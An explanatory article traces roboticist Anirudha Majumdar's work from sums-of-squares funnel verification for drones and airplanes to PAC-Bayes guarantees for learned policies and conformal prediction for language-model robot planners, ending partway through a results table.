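# Anirudha Majumdar's path from formal verification to statistical guarantees for learned robots

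## Worst-case guarantees at MIT: funnels and sums-of-squares programming, to 2017

Anirudha Majumdar is a roboticist who works on proofs that robots will act safely. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016 under Russ Tedrake, was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, and is now an associate professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Princeton. In 2026 he became one of the first two directors of Princeton Robotics, a campus-wide research initiative, according to Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’* (2026).

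### Two kinds of guarantee

A drone might have to fly through a wood on a windy day. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. Its environment is everything outside the drone that affects the task, here mainly the positions of the trees. A disturbance is an outside influence on the robot's motion, such as a gust of wind.

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a robot will succeed under every disturbance or condition in a stated set. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a drone will miss every tree as long as no gust exceeds a stated strength. The proof doesn't require knowing how often strong gusts occur, but it no longer applies if a gust exceeds that strength.

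The engineer might instead try to prove that the drone will get through at least 90% of forests like the ones sampled beforehand. This kind of proof, called a distribution-based guarantee, shows that the robot's average failure rate over environments drawn from an unknown distribution stays below a stated number. The engineer needs a sample of forests but doesn't need to describe the process that produced them. But the drone may crash in up to one forest in ten, and the engineer can't tell from the proof which forests those will be.

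Majumdar's doctoral work aimed at worst-case guarantees.

### How a funnel works

A funnel is a region around a planned trajectory that the robot provably does not leave under bounded disturbances. At MIT, Tobenkin, Manchester and Tedrake (2010), in *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, computed funnels for a controller chosen in advance. Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake (2012), in *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming*, also searched for the controller, to enlarge the set of starting states from which the robot reaches its goal. They tested the result on an Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint, and believed this was the first hardware test of such funnels. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2017) gives the fullest account. Its aim is instead to make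 the funnel as thin as possible, so that it fits between trees.

The construction starts from a model of the robot's motion, dx/dt = f(x, u, w), where x is the state (position, orientation and their rates of change), u is the control input and w is the disturbance. An optimizer finds a planned trajectory x₀(t). A feedback controller then measures the deviation from the plan, x̄ = x − x₀(t), and steers to reduce it.

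Next comes a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to each deviation and works much like the energy of a marble in a bowl. If friction drains energy everywhere, the marble cannot climb out, and nobody has to trace its path to know this. A question about infinitely many possible motions has become a question about the sign of one function. For a funnel it is enough to look at the wall. Let the funnel at time t be all deviations with V(t, x̄) ≤ ρ(t), where ρ is a threshold that may change over time. A robot that starts inside stays inside if, for every permitted w,

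V(t, x̄) = ρ(t) implies dV/dt < dρ/dt.

At the wall, in other words, V must grow more slowly than the threshold does, even under the worst permitted gust.

So that a computer can check this, Majumdar and Tedrake require the dynamics, V, ρ and the inequalities that describe the permitted disturbances to be polynomial. Real dynamics contain sines and cosines, so Majumdar and Tedrake approximate the dynamics with a third-degree Taylor expansion around the planned trajectory. The wall condition then means that a certain polynomial is never negative on a certain set.

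### The sums-of-squares test

Deciding whether a polynomial in many variables ever goes negative is NP-hard, which in practice means hopeless for large cases. Sums-of-squares programming replaces the question with an easier one: can the polynomial be a sum of squares of other polynomials? It can exactly when there is a symmetric matrix Q with

p(x) = v(x)ᵀ Q v(x), Q positive semidefinite,

where v(x) lists all monomials up to half the degree of p. Positive semidefinite means that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Put v(x) in place of z, and p(x) ≥ 0 follows.

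For p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1 and v(x) = (1, x, x²), matching coefficients determines most of Q. The constant and x⁴ terms make the top-left and bottom-right corners 1, and the missing x and x³ terms make the entries next to those corners 0. The x² term leaves one free parameter, because x² arises both as x·x and as 1·x². If the other two corners are a, the centre must be −1 − 2a, so Q has the rows (1, 0, a), (0, −1 − 2a, 0) and (a, 0, 1).

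Every value of a gives the same polynomial, but most values don't prove that it is nonnegative. For example, a = 0 makes the centre entry −1, so Q is not positive semidefinite. Positive semidefiniteness requires −1 − 2a ≥ 0 and a² ≤ 1, so a must lie between −1 and −½. Setting a = −1 gives p(x) = (x² − 1)² + x², which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares.

The acceptable values form a single interval. For matrices of any size, the solutions similarly form a convex set, because matching coefficients gives linear equations and the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. Optimizing a linear objective over such a set is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. The coefficients of p can also be unknowns, provided they enter linearly, so a computer can search for a Lyapunov function as well as check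 one.

Every nonnegative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares, but some nonnegative polynomials in several variables are not. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, gives the standard example, Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. The sum-of-squares test can therefore miss a valid funnel, but a polynomial that takes negative values cannot pass it.

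The wall condition only has to hold at the wall and for permitted gusts, and extra "multiplier" polynomials take care of that. If g(w) ≥ 0 describes the permitted disturbances, the solver looks for polynomials L and M, with M a sum of squares, that make

dρ/dt − dV/dt − L·(V − ρ) − M·g(w)

a sum of squares. (A further term of the same kind confines t to the duration of the manoeuvre.) At the wall V − ρ is zero and the L term disappears. For a permitted gust the M term only subtracts. The whole is still nonnegative, so dρ/dt − dV/dt must be as well.

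The full search is not convex because it multiplies two unknowns, L and V. Majumdar and Tedrake therefore alternate between fixing V and ρ to solve for the multipliers and fixing the multipliers to solve for V and ρ. They add a third step when the controller is also unknown. Each step is convex and none makes the result worse, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the thinnest funnel.

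The practical computation also falls short of a strict proof because it relies on the Taylor expansion and checks the wall condition at only 10 or 15 sampled instants per manoeuvre. The authors concede that this sampling "does not provide an exact funnel certificate". Jaffar checked 39,000 points on the boundary of each funnel against the true dynamics of a unicycle model and found no violations. That is reassuring for a small model, but this check also covered only sampled points.

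### A library of funnels

Each funnel took 20 to 25 minutes to compute for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and about an hour for a small airplane, which is too long for a robot that has just detected a tree in its path. Majumdar and Tedrake therefore computed a library of funnels before the flight, one per manoeuvre, so the robot only had to choose among them while flying.

A finite library of funnels can cover many flight paths because the planner can move and combine them. An aircraft's dynamics do not depend on its position, so the planner can shift a funnel to a new location and the proof still holds. If every state at the outlet of one funnel lies within the inlet of another, after shifting if necessary, the robot can fly them in succession and the guarantee holds throughout.

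In flight, the planner receives the robot's state and the positions of obstacles within sensor range. It goes through the funnels that can follow the current one, trying to shift each so that its inlet contains the robot's state and no part of it touches an obstacle, and uses the first that works. If none does, the robot falls back on a failsafe such as hovering, which the designers must have verified from every state where the robot might need it. The planner chooses again when a manoeuvre ends, when a new obstacle blocks the funnel, or when the robot has left the funnel, which should happen only if a disturbance exceeded its bound.

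This can change which route looks safe. Wind may push a drone much further off course in a hard turn than in level flight, so flying straight through a narrow gap can be safer than swerving widely around it. A planner that measures only the distance to the trees would choose the swerve. In 100 randomly generated simulated obstacle fields, a car-like vehicle that used funnels to choose its trajectories generally got further before a collision than one that chose among the same trajectories by clearance alone.

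### The airplane and the quadrotor

The hardware was a 76.6-gram model airplane with a wingspan of 0.44 metres, flying indoors at about 12 miles per hour. A motion-capture system measured the positions of the airplane and obstacles 120 times a second, and a computer on the ground did the planning.

Majumdar and Tedrake first tested a single funnel by launching the airplane 30 times from different states in the funnel's inlet. All 30 flights stayed inside the funnel for the whole manoeuvre. They had computed this funnel from the nominal model, with no disturbance term, so the trials are evidence that the model was accurate, not that the airplane could withstand gusts.

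They then built a library of 40 manoeuvres and set up 15 obstacle courses of poles, some with a hoop that left 0.23 metres of clearance beyond each wingtip. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch. The airplane got through 14 of the 15 courses, and through one of them five more times. These results exclude a few bad launches in which the planner resorted to its failsafe. In some of those, the airplane had touched the operator's hand. The researchers repeated the excluded flights. The room was too short for the planner to choose a second funnel, so the flights tested selecting and sliding funnels but not chaining them.

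In the one failure, the airplane clipped a pole near the end of its flight. The planner had picked an unusually aggressive manoeuvre that drove the control surfaces to their limits. The mathematics behind the funnel was sound, but the authors had left those limits out of the computation to save time, on the false assumption that the airplane would not reach them.

All of this still depends on there being a funnel that misses the obstacles. Majumdar and Tedrake worked out conditions that guarantee one for a simulated quadrotor flying at 2 metres per second among upright pillars. No pillar can be too deep, or too wide for the sharpest manoeuvres to get round. Any two pillars must be far enough apart either sideways, for a funnel to fit between them, or lengthwise, for the quadrotor to finish with one before it meets the next. If the sensors also have enough range and the crosswind changes the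 quadrotor's acceleration by no more than 0.1 metres per second squared, it can fly forever without a collision. Majumdar later criticised this kind of geometric condition.

### What the proof needs

A guarantee of this kind rests on four things:

- a model of the robot's dynamics, accurate up to a stated error;
- a bound that no disturbance ever exceeds;
- an estimate of the robot's state with an error small enough to establish that the state lies in the funnel's inlet;
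- regions that certainly contain all the obstacles.

In the airplane experiments, the motion-capture system provided the last two with almost no extra work, but a robot outdoors has to get them from its own sensors.

In their closing discussion, Majumdar and Tedrake acknowledge that a firm bound on disturbances may be false, or so loose that the robot becomes overcautious. They consider a probabilistic guarantee more natural in such cases. Perception systems also sometimes miss an obstacle altogether, and then, they write, "we can only hope for probabilistic guarantees". Real forests may not meet the quadrotor's geometric conditions, so they suggest designing the library using forests sampled from a probabilistic model. They also complain that solvers are immature and that collisions are difficult to check for robots with complicated shapes.

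The same call for probabilistic guarantees appears in Majumdar's thesis (2016), also titled *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*. Reading it as the origin of his later work is an inference. The extension he had in mind combined sums-of-squares programming with a known random model of the disturbances and did not involve learning from sampled environments. His group still used funnels in a later planner, which combines them with PAC-Bayes bounds, a statistical tool for learned policies.

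The thesis also addresses scale. Majumdar estimates that sums-of-squares programming can handle roughly 10 to 15 state dimensions. The limit comes from the size of the matrix Q, which for polynomials of degree six has 455 rows with 12 states and 5,456 with 30. With Amir Ali Ahmadi, he replaced positive semidefiniteness with diagonal dominance, a stricter condition that takes less computation to check. It requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix above with a = −1 meets this condition. The change turns the search into a linear program. A looser variant, which permits rescaling first, leads to a slightly harder class of problem.

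On a 12-state chain of pendulums, the full method took 1,527 seconds with the faster of two solvers, while the rescaled variant took 26 seconds and plain diagonal dominance took 10. Beyond 12 states the full method ran out of memory, but the rescaled variant handled 22 states in about 21 minutes. The two faster methods certified smaller regions. At 12 states, the rescaled variant certified a threshold ρ 79% as high as the full method's, and plain diagonal dominance certified one only 9% as high.

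A controller designed with the rescaled variant balanced the real Acrobot in all 30 trials. Majumdar also designed one for a 30-state model of the humanoid robot ATLAS, which in simulation kept its balance on one toe from a wide range of poses. The model fixed the toe to the ground with a hinge and left out motor limits and collisions between the robot's own limbs, and Majumdar calls it a first step. Faster optimization extends funnels to bigger robots but does not address obstacles that the sensors miss.

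### Worst case or average?

While at Stanford, Majumdar addressed the choice between worst cases and averages in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017). The paper treats both as risk metrics, rules that turn a range of possible costs into one number, and criticizes each. Expected cost is neutral about risk, and Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Worst-case assessment is extremely risk-averse, and a car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". Both metrics still satisfy the six axioms that they propose for any sensible metric, one of which is that a robot whose costs are never higher than another's must not count as riskier. For many applications they prefer something in between, such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst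 outcomes. The distribution-based guarantee is risk-neutral under this classification, since a failure rate is an expected cost in which each failure counts as one. They still accept expected cost where very large losses are known to be rare, and worst-case assessment for low-level control tasks such as tracking a trajectory, which is what funnels are used for.

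## PAC-Bayes bounds for learned policies, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 Majumdar was at Princeton and had a guarantee that needs only a sample of environments, not a description of them. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), Majumdar and Goldstein asked how likely a drone that has flown through a thousand obstacle courses is to get through a new one, and how to train it so that the answer can be proved. Majumdar later extended the paper with Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar, adding robot grasping and flights with a real drone.

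### The argument against describing environments

Majumdar and his co-authors discuss the limits of earlier methods in a review of previous work. Robust control, which includes funnels, needs an explicit description of the uncertainty. An engineer can often write one for a gust of wind, but the researchers consider it unrealistic for a whole environment. Some planners avoid the problem by always keeping an emergency manoeuvre available, such as a stop or a holding circle, but the researchers object that this can lead to "extremely conservative behavior". Other planners assume that obstacles are far enough apart. The researchers write that such geometric conditions are "rarely satisfied by real-world environments", and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a robot that has to grasp a mug.

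For the geometric conditions, they cite Majumdar's own 2017 paper on funnel libraries, which gives rules for the spacing of pillars. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, a 2019 poster on the same method, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar also group the funnel work with planners that need assumptions about the environment.

An engineer could in principle compute the best policy by treating the unseen environment as a hidden random variable, but would first have to write down a distribution over real-world environments, which Majumdar and Goldstein call "an extremely challenging endeavor". They assume only that such a distribution exists and that the engineer has examples from it. These arguments concern environments and don't show that a bound on gusts is a bad way to design a controller that tracks a trajectory.

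In his talks, Majumdar put more weight on cameras. In *Safety and Generalization Guarantees for Learning-Based Control of Robots* (2021), he said in San Diego that machine learning appeals to roboticists because it can process rich sensory inputs such as vision, but that existing guarantees for new environments, where there were any, needed "very restrictive assumptions". He had made the same point about cameras in Princeton Engineering's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* (2020). The abstract of *Learning-Based Robot Control from Vision* (2022) repeats the argument and adds new work on the limits that imperfect sensors impose. He made the same argument in *Generalization Theory for Robot Learning*, a talk at a machine learning workshop in July 2023, and named PAC-Bayes theory as the source of the key technique.

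Funnels leave a gap here, because a neural network that steers from camera images never produces the obstacle regions that their proof needs.

### From training runs to a bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and its designers want to know how often it will be wrong on new ones. Majumdar and Goldstein apply it to learned policies by treating a whole environment as one data point. The policy's run through that environment, called a rollout, replaces the prediction, and the cost of the run, between 0 and 1, replaces the prediction error. For obstacle avoidance, the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the failure rate.

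Suppose an engineer fixes a single policy before seeing any data and runs it in N sampled environments. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With N = 100 and δ = 0.01, that margin is about 0.15.

Training breaks this argument because the engineer picks the policy after seeing the data. The best of 50 candidates may have done well partly by luck. For the bound to hold for all 50 at once, the engineer can allow each a failure probability of only δ/50, which turns log(1/δ) into log 50 + log(1/δ). A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so this method would give an infinite bound.

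PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of candidates with a distance between two probability distributions. The engineer first fixes a prior P₀, a distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments. Training then produces a second distribution P, the posterior, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled environments,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ].

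Here C_D is the true expected cost over the unknown distribution D, and C_S is the average cost in the training environments S. The right-hand side is ε, the failure rate the engineer has to tolerate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a finite set of policies is the sum of P(i) log(P(i)/P₀(i)). It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged and grows as P concentrates on policies that were unlikely under the prior. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is loose.

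For 50 policies and a uniform prior, the divergence can't exceed log 50, or about 3.9, which it reaches when P puts all its weight on one policy. With δ = 0.01 and N = 100, log(2√N/δ) is log 2,000, or about 7.6. The added term is then at most √(11.5/200), or about 0.24. With N = 10,000, it is at most about 0.026.

The bounds that the authors report are tighter than this formula, which they use mainly for training. The underlying theorem limits the divergence between two failure rates, each treated as the bias of a coin:

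KL(C_S‖C_D) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / N.

The largest C_D that satisfies this inequality is called the KL inverse, and a small convex program finds it. The KL inverse improves most on the square-root formula when failures are rare. If none of the 50 policies failed in 100 training environments, the square-root formula would bound the failure rate at 0.24, and the KL inverse would bound it at 0.11.

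Training means choosing P to minimize the bound. For a finite set of policies, this problem is convex once one scalar is fixed, and Majumdar and his coauthors find that scalar by line search. For neural networks, they use normal distributions over the weights and optimize them by gradient descent. A collision cost jumps from 0 to 1 and so provides no useful gradient, so during training they substitute a smooth cost, such as one based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. They still compute the final bound for actual collisions.

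This procedure only requires that the engineer can evaluate any policy in each training environment, usually by simulation. It doesn't require polynomial dynamics or a search for a Lyapunov function. A guarantee obtained from simulation is about simulated environments, and it carries over to real ones only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### What the bounds were worth

In the simplest test, a simulated wheeled robot drove for five seconds at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. Its depth sensor measured distances along 20 rays. Each of the 50 policies weighted the nearby readings differently to decide how sharply to turn. Majumdar and his co-authors estimated the true failure rate from 100,000 new environments.

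| Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate, at most | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

More data strengthened the guarantee but hardly improved the robot, which was already about as good as these 50 policies allowed. Replacing the 50 policies with a continuous family that had ten adjustable weights, again with 100 training environments, raised the true success rate slightly, to 92.5%, but lowered the guaranteed rate from 82.2% to 77.6%.

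In a harder task, a simulated arm had to lift objects from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, using a depth image and a neural network. The prior favoured gripping near the middle of the object. After training on 2,000 objects, the arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An identical network trained without the divergence term lifted 78.0% and had no guarantee. According to the paper, some of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% may have come from the estimate of the training cost, which used a sample of only 1,000 policies.

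The hardware test used a policy trained in 1,000 simulated courses for the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone got through 18 of 20 real courses of cardboard cylinders. Twenty flights are too few to confirm the guarantee, because the 95% confidence interval for 18 successes out of 20 is about 68% to 99%. The drone had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked it and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested whether a policy trained in simulation could steer a real aircraft, but not whether it could do so with real sensor readings.

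The group's guarantees at the time were typically between about 80% and 95%. Majumdar told Princeton Engineering that 95% "probably isn't good enough" for a drone in a real environment. With 50 policies and δ = 0.01, about 14,000 training environments without a failure would be enough to guarantee 99.9%. But these policies did fail, and a bound on the failure rate cannot be lower than the rate itself.

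The group next worked on both the policies and the priors. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2021) used human demonstrations for initial learning and then optimized the PAC-Bayes bound. A robot arm trained this way picked up 25 different real mugs. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2021) used a neural network to choose among ready-made manoeuvres based on visual input. This is similar to using a funnel library, but the manoeuvres have no funnels. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models and Real-World Data* (2021) used generative models to obtain its prior, so that a limited number of real environments could support a stronger bound.

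### When the distribution changes

All of these guarantees assume that the robot's training and test environments come from the same distribution. In *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, a review of how robots should collect data, Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) stress both this requirement and the standard theorems' need for independent samples. Majumdar's approach helps with independence because it treats each environment as one data point, so successive moments within a run can depend on each other. The training environments must still represent those the robot will meet, and even a thousand streets from one city are a poor sample of streets in general.

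This objection is serious because no instrument shows whether a street belongs to the training distribution. An assumed limit on wind speed can also be false, but an anemometer will show when the wind exceeds it.

One way to meet the objection is to guarantee performance for every distribution close to the original. In the extended paper, the authors assume that the new distribution D′ satisfies KL(D′‖D) ≤ B for some number B. They then look for the largest failure rate c′ for which some c satisfies both

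KL(C_S‖c) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / N and KL(c′‖c) ≤ B.

The first condition limits how high the failure rate c could be under the original distribution, given the training results. The second limits how much higher the failure rate c′ could be under a nearby distribution. This is again a worst case, but over distributions instead of gusts.

In their test, the obstacles in the new environments were on average 0.11 metres larger in radius, which is 41% of the robot's own radius, and B was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, they could guarantee a success rate of 80.3%, while the actual rate was about 91.8%. The ordinary bound, which covered only the original distribution, guaranteed 93.0%. More data can't remove most of the difference between the two guarantees, because even a robot known to fail in exactly 5.4% of the original environments could, at this value of B, fail in up to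 about 17% of the new ones.

B is harder to obtain. The researchers could calculate it because they had written both distributions themselves. Someone who has only examples from the training distribution can't, especially when the robot has yet to encounter the new distribution. If the new distribution includes anything that was impossible under the old one, such as a new kind of obstacle, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The method therefore suits only changes in how often known conditions occur.

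Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, turned the problem round. If a robot fails more often than its bound allows, that is evidence that the distribution has changed. They used a version of the bound that holds for one policy drawn from P, since a robot in use runs only one. Let τ be the amount by which the average cost in n new environments exceeds the bound. If the new environments were no harder than the old ones, the probability of a result at least this bad would be at most

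exp(−2nτ²),

provided the bound itself holds. With a bound of 0.1, three failures in a row give exp(−4.86), or about 0.008. A second detector uses confidence intervals and lets the engineer choose the maximum rate of false alarms. Either one can also report that conditions are no worse than before, or that it can't tell.

The researchers trained a robot arm in simulation to grasp mugs, with a bound of 0.1, and then tested a real arm on bowls. Both detectors found a shift after three bowls. The researchers also flew a drone in wind from a fan. The drone's depth images could not show the wind, but the detectors again found a shift at the highest fan setting, about 5 metres per second. But when the obstacles were moved closer together, neither detector reached the 95% threshold within ten flights.

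The detectors react only to changes that hurt performance. In one simulation, the obstacles were arranged differently but average performance was almost the same. The new detectors flagged 0.1% of the test sets, while two common methods that inspect a network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% as unfamiliar.

The drawback is that the robot has to perform badly before anyone learns that the guarantee no longer holds, though this hardly matters when the failure is a dropped bowl. The drone experiments count near misses as partial costs, so a detector doesn't always need a crash. Farid and colleagues suggest that later versions might use predicted costs instead. An alarm means the operator should stop relying on the old bound, but it doesn't provide a new one.

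### Worst-case wind, sampled obstacles

The remaining approach, in Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer's *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021), uses funnels again. They acknowledge that under Majumdar's earlier method, a guarantee for a drone trained in one wind profile no longer holds when the profile changes. Robust control doesn't have this weakness, but its guarantees usually cover only low-level tasks and rarely extend to cameras or complicated traffic. They conclude that learning and robust control have "complementary benefits".

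The 2018 paper had counted gusts as part of the environment, so the training distribution had to include them. Gurgen and colleagues separate the two. They want a distribution over policies P that achieves

inf_P sup_w E_E E_π [ c(π, E, w) ],

where c is the cost of running policy π in environment E under disturbance w. The supremum over w covers every disturbance within a stated limit. The expectation over E is an average over environments from the unknown distribution.

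Nobody can simulate every possible gust, so the planner chooses among manoeuvres that each have a funnel. In training, a manoeuvre counts as successful only if its entire funnel misses the obstacles. Let C(π, E) be the cost under this stricter rule. As long as the robot flies the same sequence of manoeuvres, it stays inside the funnels, and its real cost can't exceed C for any wind within the limit. Because C doesn't depend on the disturbance w, an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on the average of C covers all permitted disturbances.

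Gurgen and colleagues tried this in two simulations, each with 4,000 training environments for the bound and δ = 0.01. In one, a car wove through slower traffic on a five-lane highway by keeping or changing lanes. The bound on its expected cost was 16.23%, and the measured cost was 13.77% without disturbances and 14.44% with them. They also trained a planner on trajectories without funnels. Its bound was 16.66%, which held without disturbances, when the cost was 15.78%, but not with them, when the cost was 17.38%. In the other simulation, a drone flew among 50 cylinders using depth images. The bound was 19.7%, and the measured cost was 15.7% in still air and 19.0% in wind.

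These percentages measure the average share of planned manoeuvres that the robot fails to complete, so a car that crashes on its tenth and last manoeuvre scores only 10%. The paper presents the 16.23% bound as success in at least 83.77% of new environments, but strictly it limits only the average share of unfinished manoeuvres, and the proportion of runs that end in a crash can be higher.

The proof also has a gap. Wind moves the drone slightly, which changes the image it sees and may lead it to choose a different manoeuvre from the one assessed in training. Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little, because a good controller keeps the drone close to its planned path. Their results are consistent with that, but are weaker evidence about the worst case, because the car's disturbances were drawn at random from the permitted range instead of being chosen to do the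 most harm.

Within those limits, the planner removes the objection for wind but not for obstacles or traffic, which still have to come from the training distribution.

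## Conformal prediction for perception and language-model planners, from 2023

In PAC-Bayes training, the engineer starts by choosing a prior over policies. By 2023, roboticists were increasingly using large pretrained models instead, such as language models that plan a task from a written request and vision models that locate furniture. Majumdar's group had not trained these models, so it needed a guarantee that could be added after training.

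Majumdar made the case for such methods in *Robots that know when they don't know*, a talk he gave at Stanford in October 2023 and repeated, with small changes, at Carnegie Mellon in October 2024 and Georgia Tech in January 2025. He warned that vision systems can miss unfamiliar objects and that language-model planners can "hallucinate outputs that lead to unsafe outcomes". He wanted an approach that "complements and scales with the growing capabilities of foundation models", which are large models trained on broad data. His tools were conformal prediction and generalization theory, which includes PAC-Bayes. In the slides for *CAREER* (2022), he had named only generalization theory as the key idea, with PAC-Bayes as the example.

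Describing conformal prediction as a replacement for PAC-Bayes training is an inference, since the talk abstracts don't present it that way. In 2023 Majumdar even presented the group's conformal work under the title *Generalization Theory for Language-Instructed Robots*. The closest thing to a stated reason for such a change is in *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which lists the group's own PAC-Bayes papers among methods that "require end-to-end training and a good prior". Majumdar also co-organized a workshop at the robotics conference RSS in 2025. According to its announcement, existing tools, often based on optimization, cannot deal with the complexity of AI-enabled robots. That criticism applies more directly to methods such as sums-of-squares programming than to PAC-Bayes training.

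### How the threshold works

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples, the calibration set, to turn any model's scores into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a language model has to choose a robot's next action and gives each option a score between 0 and 1. For each of 400 calibration scenarios, an engineer records 1 minus the score of the right action, so a large number means the model did badly. The engineer sorts these 400 errors from smallest to largest. If the tolerated failure rate ε is 0.15, the threshold is the error at position

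⌈(400 + 1)(1 − 0.15)⌉ = ⌈340.85⌉ = 341.

If the 341st smallest error is 0.8, the planner will keep every option that scores at least 0.2.

A new scenario from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 errors. The set contains the right action if the new error is no larger than the 341st, which has a probability of at least 341/401, just over 85%. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its scores are accurate. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add that if the errors have a continuous distribution, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(N + 1), here a quarter of a percentage point. The PAC-Bayes bounds for grasping were more than ten percentage points below the measured success rate. But a PAC-Bayes bound applies to a policy that acts alone, while conformal prediction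 reaches its target by returning more than one answer when necessary.

The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new scenarios, and an engineer usually has only one calibration set. For a fixed set, coverage follows a Beta distribution, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. With the 341st error as the threshold, nearly half of all possible calibration sets would give coverage below 85%, and one in a hundred would give less than about 81%. The group therefore replaces ε with a stricter setting ε′ that satisfies

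Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v) ≥ 1 − ε, where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε′⌋.

Beta⁻¹ is the value that a Beta-distributed variable falls below with probability δ. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, δ is the chance that unrepresentative data invalidate the guarantee. For N = 400, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the largest v that works is 44, so ε′ is about 0.11 and the threshold becomes the 357th smallest error.

Higher targets need far more data. At δ = 0.01, a calibration set of 400 examples supports a guarantee of at most about 98.9%, even with the largest error as the threshold. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a confidence level of 99.99% to predict where people near a robot might be. Guaranteeing that level for a fixed calibration set at the same δ would take about 46,000 independent examples.

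### KnowNo: a planner that asks for help

The group and Google DeepMind applied this method to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. There is no model of what the person meant, so the robot's interpretation can't be checked the way a funnel can be checked against a model of the robot's physics. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) cites the 2023 paper's system, KnowNo, as a way to limit risk when no independent check is available.

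KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four different candidate actions, labeled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software then asks the model which letter is right and uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score. Scoring letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on length. Conformal prediction removes the low-scoring options. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person stops it if the right action is not among the remaining options.

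If people always answer correctly, the plan fails only when the set omits the right action, so 85% coverage means a planning success rate of at least 85%. Users can choose the target, and Princeton Engineering suggests that they would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one that cleans a living room.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration because each action affects what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent samples. Errors would also accumulate if each step had its own 85% guarantee. Even with independent errors, a three-step plan would be right only about 61% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole sequence as one data point and give it the lowest score that any correct action receives:

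score(sequence) = min over t of score(correct action at step t).

If the lowest score passes the threshold, all the others do too. The robot can apply one threshold at each step, without knowing what comes later, and still have a guarantee for the whole plan. In the calibration sequences, every earlier action is correct. A mistake could take the robot into situations unlike any in those sequences, but the guarantee still holds because a mistake happens only after a set has omitted the right action, and any such run is already a failure in the proof.

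Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three physical robot setups. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the prompt. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had to pick up items and sometimes put them in a drawer or a waste bin, following instructions that could be ambiguous or unsafe. The third had two arms that could each reach only part of a table, and every instruction was ambiguous. KnowNo's plans there were correct in 84% of scenarios, against a target of 85%, and it asked for help in 92%. In ten physical trials, it succeeded in nine and asked for help in nine.

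In the sorting and kitchen tests, the researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options until their combined score reaches a chosen total. They adjusted that total in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Test | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 100% |
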